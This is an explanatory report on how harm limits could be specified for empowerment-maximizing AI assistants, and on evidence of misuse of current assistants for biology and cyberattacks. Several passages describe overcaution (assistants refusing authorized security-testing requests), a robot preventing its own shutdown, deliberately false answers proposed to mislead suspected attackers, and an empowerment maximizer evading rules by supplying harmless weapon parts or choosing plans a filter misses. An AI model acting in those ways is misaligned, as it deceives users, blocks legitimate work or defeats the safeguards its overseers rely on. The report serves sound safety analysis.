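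Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system doing scientific research might gain more power than the people it works for, because it alone could understand some of its results. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people were gaining power as well. On Pettit's view, it would be a serious problem if the system could interfere with people whenever it chose. They would be like slaves whose generous master grants them new privileges every year but can withdraw them at any time.

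## Can a limit on harm be written without specifying human values?

A designer can write a limit on harm that specifies very few human values, but the limits that specify the fewest give wrong answers in ordinary cases. Nussbaum, Steiner and Pettit offer reasons to object when a man acquires the power to kill his neighbor. An AI system needs a more exact constraint that it can apply to any request. The candidates range from a guaranteed minimum of power, which names no outcome as bad, to a model trained on people's judgments of harm, which depends on human values throughout.

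Four requests illustrate the differences. A cook wants a kitchen knife, and there is a one in a million chance that the cook will kill someone with it. A woman wants a gun because her former partner has threatened to kill her. A baker wants a plan to put the bakery across the street out of business, either by charging less or by spreading a false rumor about rats. A biologist wants to know how a virus could escape the immune system, which would help make either a vaccine or a weapon. Most people would hand over the knife and give the honest business advice. They disagree about the gun, and they would want to know who the biologist was before answering.

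### A guaranteed minimum for everyone else

The simplest limit requires that each person other than the user keep at least m bits of power. Unlike the protection in Heitzig and Potham's aggregate score, this limit holds no matter how many people would gain from breaking it. Heitzig and Potham defend their score with the idea of minimal individual rights, which comes from the economists Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura.

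In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch a limit on aggregate power instead. It permits an action only if the expected long-term score is at least what it would be if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. Within that limit, the system could pursue some other aim, such as assisting one user. But the limit guarantees nothing to any particular person. In the earlier example of a weapon and two people with 3 bits each, it permits the weapon if the chance of an immediate attack is 1 in 14 or less, the same threshold as before, because the user's gain can still make up for the bystander's loss. Heitzig and Potham also warn that forbidding any decline could make the problem unsolvable. In an epidemic, for example, everyone's power might fall whatever the system did.

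A separate minimum for each person rules out such trades, but it fails if the system applies it to expected power. By the earlier formula, a neighbor with eight goals and a chance p of dying has 3 + 2 log₂(1 − p) bits. If the minimum is 1 bit, the system could accept any p up to 50%. For a neighbor who starts with 30 bits, it could accept a 99.99% chance of death.

The minimum therefore has to apply to what actually happens to people. One workable rule is

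Σ Pr(I < m) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over everyone except the user who now has at least m bits, and ε is the largest expected number of people that the designer will allow to fall below the minimum. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the cook gets the knife. (If ε were zero, nobody would.) For a virus that could kill a million people, the chance of misuse would have to be below 1 in 100 billion, so the biologist gets no answer.

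This rule has a perverse result in the gun example. The more likely the former partner is to attack, the more likely the woman is to shoot him, and the stronger the rule's grounds for refusing her the gun. The rule doesn't count her own death because it covers only other people. If the designer extends it to cover her, both giving her the gun and refusing it may lead to a death, and the assistant may have no permissible action.

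The rule also permits both of the baker's plans, because a bankrupt rival still has far more than the minimum. It would even let the baker burn down the rival's shop at night, as long as nobody was inside.

The designer must supply m, ε, a list of goals, and a forecast of what the user will do, and must decide that the dead have no power. None of this involves ranking one way of life above another, although choosing ε means judging how much risk of death is acceptable.

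### Penalties for lost options

A bankrupt baker has lost options, so a designer could instead penalize the assistant for every option that other people lose. Researchers developed penalties of this kind for robots that damage their surroundings on the way to a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is on the shortest path. They subtract β × d from the robot's reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty and d is the relative reachability measure:

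d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

Here R₁(s) is how easily the robot can reach state s now, R₀(s) is how easily it could have reached s from a baseline situation, and the sum runs over all |S| states. If breaking the vase puts a tenth of the states permanently out of reach and changes nothing else, d is at most 0.1. The designer sets β high enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase but low enough to let it break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

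The robot's behavior depends on the baseline against which its effects are measured. If the baseline is the situation in which the robot started, the robot has a reason to prevent every irreversible change. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may put the vase back afterward, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

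Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of auxiliary goals in place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes any change in how well the robot could pursue those goals:

penalty = Σ |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q is the reward the robot could still earn on one auxiliary goal. The designer supplies the goals, but they can be random. In one simulation, five were enough to prevent side effects without any list of things to protect. The penalty covers both gains and losses in Q because a robot that prevents its own shutdown has gained abilities and become harder to correct.

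Both penalties measure what the robot can do, as Heitzig and Potham point out. A penalty meant to limit harm by an empowered user has to measure what bystanders can do. Let C₀ be a bystander's capability for a goal if the assistant does nothing, and C₁ their capability if it helps the user. The penalty for that bystander is the average of max(C₀ − C₁, 0) over their goals, and the total penalty is the sum over all bystanders. Penalizing gains too would be a mistake, because every life saved by a vaccine would then count as damage.

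A limit on harm can miss harm that happens some time after the help. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact after the robot acts, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the next baseline. Giving someone a gun is similar, since nobody has lost any options when the user receives it. Krakovna and colleagues propose projecting forward what happens if the system acts and if it doesn't, then comparing the two at every later step. For a gun, that means forecasting what the user will do.

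Even with a good forecast, the penalty measures the wrong thing. Suppose half of the rival's goals depend on keeping the bakery. Honest advice that is certain to close it carries a penalty of 0.5, while a gun with a 1% chance of killing the rival carries 0.01, so the advice counts as fifty times worse than the gun. If the biologist has a one in a million chance of killing a million people, the penalty is 1, the same as for one certain death, and the lives a vaccine might save do not reduce it.

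The penalty can also miss a real loss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* points out that a state can remain accessible to a bystander even when other people entirely control the access. For example, a neighbor who needs an armed man's permission to leave home can still reach every place in town if the man always gives it.

Like the guaranteed minimum, this limit doesn't require the designer to state that any outcome is bad. The designer supplies a baseline, a list of goals, a forecast and β. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that Grinsztajn and colleagues showed in 2021 that a system can learn which actions are irreversible from the order in which events occur. But breaking eggs is also irreversible, and the order of events doesn't show that it matters less than breaking a leg.

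### What would have happened otherwise

People ordinarily judge harm by how well off someone is and what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson turn this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) and illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived. Half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients given it, would have recovered without it.

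The expected harm is

h = E[max(0, U* − U)]

where U is how well off the person is after the action, U* is how well off the same person would have been under a default action, and E is the average over everything that could happen. A harm-averse system then maximizes U − λh, with λ setting how much extra weight harm receives. In a model of the drug aripiprazole built from clinical trials, a dose chosen this way could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit. So limiting harm may cost users little, at least where the benefit levels off as the harm grows.

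Richens and colleagues mostly consider one person and one decision, but their formula can easily be extended to a user and a bystander. Suppose the bystander's life is worth 1, the knife is worth b to the cook, and the cook would kill the bystander with probability p. If refusing is the default, supplying the knife is better when b is greater than (1 + λ)p. With b at a thousandth of a life and λ at 9, the cook gets the knife if p is below 1 in 10,000. This is a sensible answer, but it requires someone to decide what a kitchen knife is worth compared with a life.

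Somebody also has to choose the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They add a third condition for "strict" harm: the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. For example, an autonomous car can't stop in time to avoid a collision, so it swerves into a fence. This injures its driver, Bob, but the collision would have injured him more severely. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob believes he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding that alternative to the model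 makes the same injury a strict harm.

Their examples also show how much the judgment of harm depends on the default. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he has not harmed Robin, who had no reason to expect them. If he considers tipping an American waiter but keeps the money, he arguably has harmed the waiter, because waiters in the United States depend on tips. He would not have harmed a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they consider it an advantage that their definition shows exactly where people disagree.

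The choice of default also settles the case of the two bakeries. If the rival's default is the income it would earn in fair competition, the rumor harms it and lower prices do not. Most people would want that answer, but it follows only because the designer has written the rules of fair competition into the default. In the gun case, the designer must similarly decide whether a man who is trying to kill someone is still entitled to his own safety. In the biologist's case, if the default is silence, the assistant causes harm when it explains the virus and someone makes a weapon. If the default is that scientists share what they know, the assistant may cause harm by keeping quiet while people die for lack of a vaccine.

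The two groups disagree about which kind of default works better. Beckers and colleagues object that if following the guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them does no harm by definition, even if the patient has a fatal allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default there should be no treatment, and that the practitioner has to choose the default case by case. They also offer a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies either way, but on Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harms him by staying on the bank.

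A related problem arises when a user could get a weapon elsewhere. If the user would have bought the same gun from a shop an hour later and killed the victim anyway, the simple formula assigns no harm to the assistant that supplied it. Richens and colleagues can avoid this by ignoring the effect of the assistant's action on what the user does next. They call the result path-specific harm, and again leave people to decide which effects to ignore.

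Newer work tries to avoid a fixed default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions and measures the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average. But Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a circular ranking. Their example involves three tuberculosis treatments, and a simpler one has the same structure. Suppose one patient does best on treatment C, then B, then A. A second does best on B, then A, then C, and a third does best on A, then C, then B. Switching everyone from A to B helps two patients and harms one, as does switching from B to C or from C back to A. Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition based on expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. However, if utility depends only on survival, such a definition cannot distinguish the two treatments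 that Richens and colleagues began with.

A designer could use the bystander's power in place of a utility function. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which describes harm as a "value-laden" measure, does something similar by measuring lost empowerment. This removes the judgment about well-being but still requires the baseline. It also misses harms that leave people's options intact, such as secretly filming a neighbor in the shower.

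### Leaving harmful goals off the list

A designer can change which abilities count as power instead of adding a penalty. Under a goal such as "the red lamp is on, whether or not the neighbor is alive," the ability to kill the neighbor doesn't count. The goal covers both outcomes, just as the broad goal covered both the standing house and the burned one.

This removes the reward for supplying a weapon, but it adds no penalty. An assistant that counts only its user's power would still supply anything that also has a harmless use. Matches can light a stove, so even a self-declared arsonist would get them. The baker would get both plans, because both make the baker's shop more successful. The biologist would get an answer, whoever they were. The woman would get the gun because surviving an attack is a harmless goal, but her former partner would get one just as easily if he were the user.

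Leaving out harmful goals has a dangerous side effect if the assistant also counts other people's power. Heitzig and Potham's system uses the same list of goals to measure what people can do and to forecast what they will do. Without the lethal goals, its forecast of an attack in the earlier example drops from 50% to zero, assuming that nobody fires the weapon while pursuing a harmless goal. The weapon then has no measured benefit or risk, so a system that chooses probabilistically between supplying and refusing it would supply it half the time.

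The designer can prevent this by keeping two lists, one of goals that count as power and a longer one of goals that people might pursue. Then any chance of an attack is a reason to withhold a device that can only kill. But deciding which goals belong only on the second list means specifying some human values. Using separate lists also rules out the shortcut of making every possible state a goal.

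A condition called non-obstruction also depends on a chosen set of goals. An AI system meets it if, for every goal in the set, a person can do at least as well with the system switched on as with it switched off. Refusing to supply matches never violates the condition, because the person wouldn't have the system's help if it were off. But fireproofing the neighbor's house does violate it if burning the house down is in the set, so the system may fireproof the house only if whoever chose the set left arson out.

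### Learning from people's judgments

A system can also learn what counts as harm from examples that people have judged. Its designer doesn't have to write a default or a utility function, because the judgments already reflect both. Americans would probably say that Batman harmed the waiter, while Europeans would probably say that he didn't. Nearly everyone in both groups would object to the rumor about rats but not to the lower prices. This method therefore handles the baker's request better than any of the simpler formulas.

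The designer has to choose the judges and the examples, and decide how much authority the judgments have. Judges from countries with different gun laws would train different systems. Few people could tell which facts about a virus are dangerous, so specialists would have to judge the biologist's request.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts two ways of ranking an AI system's task against the harm it may cause. Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a penalty for side effects from feedback but put the assigned task first, so the system reduces side effects only as far as a fixed loss of performance allows. The 2026 paper reverses the order, so the system first rules out actions that are unacceptable for the people they affect and then pursues its own objective among the rest. The order matters when a user's task requires a weapon, because a system that puts the task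 first may still carry it out.

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that limits what this method can guarantee. It covers any objective that scores only the action, the circumstances and the outcome, including one learned from human feedback. For every such objective, under mild conditions, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the system choose needlessly harmful actions. Retraining the system after the change doesn't help if the objective stays the same.

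For example, suppose people judge a death after the second treatment to be worse than a death after the first, because the second treatment kills some patients. A system trained on those judgments will choose the first treatment. It would still do so if a new strain of the disease reversed the effects and the first treatment became the one that killed some patients. Similarly, an assistant that has learned which chemistry questions are dangerous may answer a question that became dangerous after a new discovery.

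The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. It also assumes a fixed objective. People who keep reviewing new cases can correct the judgments, and a model that reasons about what would have happened otherwise is not limited to outcomes. For AI agents based on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* finds that most research has tested finished models. For example, R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize a risky series of actions, and AgentHarm measures how readily agents complete harmful tasks.

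### The four requests compared

The table assumes the assistant has an accurate forecast of what each user will do. The row on excluded goals describes an assistant that counts only its user's power.

| Limit | Kitchen knife | Gun for self-defense | Ruining a rival | Vaccine or weapon knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | Supplies | Refuses if she is likely to need it | Helps, even with the rumor | Refuses almost everyone |
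| Penalty for lost options | Supplies | Depends on the size of the penalty | Penalizes honest and dishonest plans alike | Refuses unless misuse is very unlikely |
| Causal harm | Supplies | Depends on what the attacker is entitled to | Helps only with the honest plan, given a suitable default | Depends on the default and on λ |
| Excluded goals | Supplies | Supplies, to the attacker too | Helps, even with the rumor | Answers anyone |
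| Learned judgments | Supplies | Depends on who judged | Helps only with the honest plan | Depends on the judges' expertise |

The knife is a weak test because all five limits allow it. The baker's request is the most revealing because only two of the limits, causal harm and learned judgments, distinguish the honest plan from the rumor, and both rely on human ideas about fair competition.

### How much value specification is left?

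The baker's request supports the view that any workable limit on harm requires specifying human values after all. The best argument for this view comes from the cases of the golf clubs and the tip. Beckers and colleagues observe that the two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities. A formula that uses only causal structure and utilities must therefore give the same result for both, but people judge them differently. To match people's judgments, a formula must include something about their customs. A measure of empowerment uses even less information, because it leaves out well-being.

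This argument applies to serious harms too. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals one dollar from Bob, just before a more skillful thief would have stolen two, with someone who shoots Bob to spare him from death by torture. The two cases have identical causal models, but the thief seems to have harmed Bob and the shooter does not. They handle the difference by asking a different causal question in each case, and a person has to decide which question to ask.

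The opposing view is that a limit needs only a short list of grave harms, such as murder and mass death, rather than a full account of human values. AI developers already use such lists. The best argument for this view is that a short list requires specifying far less. A full account would have to rank outcomes against each other, and twenty yes-or-no facts about the world make 1,048,576 possible outcomes, or about 550 billion pairs. A rule against outcomes in which the user has murdered someone depends on only one of those facts. Real values follow patterns, so nobody would have to rank every pair separately, but the difference is still enormous.

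The choice of default also causes the least trouble for grave harms. Tipping customs vary by country, but people everywhere expect their neighbors not to poison them. The usual objections to inferring what people want also have little force when the inference is that they want to survive an epidemic. Krakovna and colleagues note that strict constraints work well when designers know exactly what a system must avoid, but are too rigid as a general remedy for side effects. With a few strict constraints in place, the rest of the objective could stay goal-agnostic.

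The first view is right that any adequate limit depends on human values, but that doesn't mean designers must specify most of them. The short list is weak for a different reason: it names harms without settling how much risk of each to accept. People agree that an engineered plague would be terrible, but the biologist's request is still hard to judge because refusing it could also lead to deaths. Turner and colleagues doubt that designers can specify all the relevant constraints in advance, and new technology may well produce serious harms that nobody has listed.

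Even a definition of catastrophe requires a point of comparison. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a baseline value and discusses a similar proposal in which the baseline is how well an agent would do if it always left the decision to a human. That baseline requires little agreement about values, but it gives the wrong answer when the human is planning an attack.

Exceptions are a further difficulty, because a rule against helping anyone kill needs one for self-defense, which legal systems define differently. A list limited to murder and mass death also would not protect the rival bakery, or a neighbor whose house burns down while it is empty. Designers could reasonably leave the bakery to commercial law. They could add arson to the list to cover the house, but then the assistant would need information about who owns the house and whether the owner agreed to the fire.

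## What does misuse of today's AI assistants show?

Misuse of today's AI assistants, meaning their deliberate use to cause harm, shows that a system can give people the means to do harm even if nobody designed it to increase their power. Developers train assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT to be helpful within limits, not to maximize empowerment. But a helpful answer often enables the user to do something new, which can include hacking a network.

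Today's assistants have two protections that a goal-agnostic empowerment maximizer lacks. They mostly wait for requests, and they will probably refuse to help someone who says they plan to commit arson. If people can misuse these assistants anyway, misuse of a system without those protections is likely to be worse.

### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains the main worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), in a section titled "A surprising and terrible empowerment". The phrase comes from computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would give extreme individuals destructive power once limited to states.

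Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei argues that few people have had both. A disturbed loner might carry out a school shooting but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career, so they have a lot to lose. A capable AI system could give the loner the same ability without the same reasons for restraint.

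Suppose one trained virologist in a million would want to cause a plague, but one in 100,000 members of the general public would. Each member of the public who gains the ability then adds ten times as much risk as one more virologist would, and the public is also far larger.

Some people have had both skill and motive. Amodei mentions the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. Spreading that ability would put more people in a position to act, even if skilled people were just as likely as others to want mass murder. The argument therefore doesn't depend on skilled people being less likely to want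 it, which a few cases can't prove.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people would use such an ability even if they had it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of patient work. Amodei replies that these deterrents are flimsy protection, since motives change and ideological terrorists often do put in the time. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of people and several years. This seems a good reason for precautions, although the argument doesn't include an estimate of how many people have the motive.

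The argument also exposes a problem with Heitzig and Potham's score. Because the score rewards empowering weak users most, it would favor unskilled people, and Amodei expects the motive to do harm to be more common among them.

### Novices in the laboratory

The danger depends partly on uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something dangerous. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). This result did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do real laboratory work.

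*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the people who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

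AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some of the intermediate work. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. It had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

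The trial's null result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because with only nine successes the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that the respondents predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

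Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The pooled range includes a doubling but not a tripling, at least for beginners doing hands-on work.

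One explanation for the small effect is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing something or watching it done. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better answers from an AI system would not remove it.

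But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND of a task in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so nearly four in five appeared to have failed at the hands-on work. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Among them, the success rate was 41%, about twice as high as it had seemed.

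People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too optimistic for everyone else. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that frontier models can now accurately guide a user through recreating a live, disease-causing virus. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

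Inexperience may also be less of an obstacle than the trial suggests. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. They warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on attackers' inexperience for protection.

### Biology on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the work is entirely digital. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They randomly assigned the 47 participants with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, while the other ten alternated between the two.

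Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. On many of the tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

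The one exception was a long virology problem on which AI made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, AI helped on the other problems partly by helping participants find the right information.

Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered dangerous use. But many of the problems they were given came from general biology tests, which a filter aimed at weapons should perhaps let through.

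Developers also run trials before releasing a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

Comparing a model with its rivals measures how much danger its release would add. As in the earlier example of a user who could have bought the same gun from a shop an hour later, this depends on what is already available elsewhere. But if each developer measures uplift only against the latest rival, every release can seem harmless while the total uplift keeps growing. If ten successive releases each raised the chance of success by a tenth, the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high.

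### Breaking into computer networks

According to Amodei, AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, including large attacks and espionage by states. He worries about them less than about biological attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

In experiments, AI has helped beginners with hacking only a little. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomized trial, run from September 2025 to January 2026, that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. In the trial, 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Most of AI's effects on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion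 rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical skills. It helped novices most with the first steps, which suggests that some of them would otherwise have given up early.

Models working alone have since become far more capable. AISI tests them on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI cautioned at the time that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

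AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test from December. The Zero Energy range had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

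AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. Even so, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

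In the RAND cyber trial, people attacked the systems with an AI model's help, so their inexperience limited what they could do, whereas on Zero Energy the model did all the work. Someone with access to such a model without safeguards might need little skill beyond the ability to describe a target, so a trial of novices using AI for advice would greatly underestimate what that person could do.

Heitzig and Potham's measure rewards reliability, so it would score these two kinds of help very differently. Suppose a user is certain to attain eight goals, and an assistant could help with a ninth, harmful one. With the exponent ζ at 2, a 5% chance of success at the harmful goal adds about 0.0005 bits, a 17% chance adds about 0.005, and certain success adds 0.17. Coaching a novice through the laboratory tasks of 2025 would therefore have added almost nothing to the score of an assistant guided by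 this measure. Providing a hacking tool that always worked would add several hundred times as much.

### The limits that developers set

Developers limit misuse in several ways. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using *Claude's new constitution*, which it published in January 2026. The document consists mostly of principles and the reasons for them. According to Amodei, it also prohibits a few things outright, including helping to produce biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

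A firm rule like this forbids the help no matter how unlikely the user is to cause harm, so unlike the thresholds calculated earlier, it doesn't require predicting what the user will do. But someone still has to decide what counts as helping to produce a weapon, which is difficult for requests like the biologist's.

Training doesn't always make a model follow its rules, because users can find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around them. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has also used classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. Amodei says they are generally very robust, even against sophisticated attacks. In some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of producing answers. He worries that competitors could remove theirs to save money, since no law requires them and some companies have none.

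A developer can also hold back a model. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Moonshot tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of its model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the remaining skill presumably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model less useful.

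### Refusing harmless requests

Every filter sometimes blocks people who mean no harm. Suppose a million people ask an assistant about biology, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that stops 99% of the attackers and wrongly blocks one harmless user in a thousand would block about ten attackers and a thousand other people. About 99% of the people it blocked would be innocent, even though it classified 99.9% of users correctly. Blocking that many innocent people may be justified to prevent a plague, but it would be much harder to justify to prevent minor vandalism.

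The RAND trial gives some idea of how refusals hinder legitimate users. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The participants were volunteers attacking simulated systems in an authorized study, so helping them would have harmed nobody. A company's own security staff might well get the same refusals when they test its network.

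The tasks really were cyberattacks, and the same words from a criminal would have deserved a refusal. A filter that checks only the request therefore can't always avoid mistakes. It would need information about who the user is, or at least some evidence of permission. Because the tasks were cyberattacks, this result doesn't measure how often assistants refuse ordinary harmless questions.

The share of requests that a model refuses doesn't show whether it refuses the right ones. In a test with 100 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, a model that refuses all 200 would have a refusal rate of 100%, while one that refuses 95 dangerous requests and 5 harmless ones would have a rate of 50%. The second model is better for almost any purpose, because it refuses nearly as many dangerous requests and still answers most of the harmless ones.

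Several benchmarks from 2026 deal with refusals in biology. *BioTIER* tests refusals as a targeted way to reduce biological risk. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* is about measuring an assistant's usefulness together with its risk. It cites RefusalBench, in which Weidener and colleagues argue that refusal rates misrank models on biological research prompts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because misled attackers waste time they would otherwise spend looking elsewhere. That might work against attackers, but a false answer would be much worse than a refusal for an honest biologist whom the system mistook for an attacker. Instead of asking a colleague, as they could after a refusal, the biologist may trust the answer and spend months on a failed experiment or draw a wrong conclusion about a vaccine.

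### Would these limits hold for an empowerment maximizer?

A company specified the values behind each of these limits. Anthropic decided which weapons its firm rule covers, and Moonshot decided which knowledge to remove. Neither needed a complete account of human values, which supports the earlier argument for a short list of grave harms. An empowerment maximizer could have the same list, but its objective would give it a reason to look for whatever the list left out.

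Suppose a rule forbids an assistant from giving its user a weapon that would raise the user from 3 bits to 4. The assistant could instead supply two parts that are harmless separately, along with general lessons on joining them. The user could then bring about the same 16 outcomes as with the finished weapon, so the assistant would gain the full bit without breaking the rule as written. A broader rule could cover the parts but would also block people who need one of them for something else.

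Filters have a similar weakness, even if they rarely make mistakes. Suppose an assistant is considering 1,000 plans. Ten are dangerous and would each add 5 bits to the user's power, while the other 990 are harmless and would each add 1 bit. A filter blocks nine of the dangerous plans and lets the other 991 plans through. An assistant that picked among these at random would choose the remaining dangerous plan about 0.1% of the time, but one that maximized the user's power would choose it every time.

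Heitzig and Potham's probabilistic rule would reduce this effect only slightly. If each additional bit made a plan ten times as likely, the assistant would still choose the dangerous plan about 91% of the time. The filter is equally accurate in each case, but the objective gives higher scores to the plans it misjudges.

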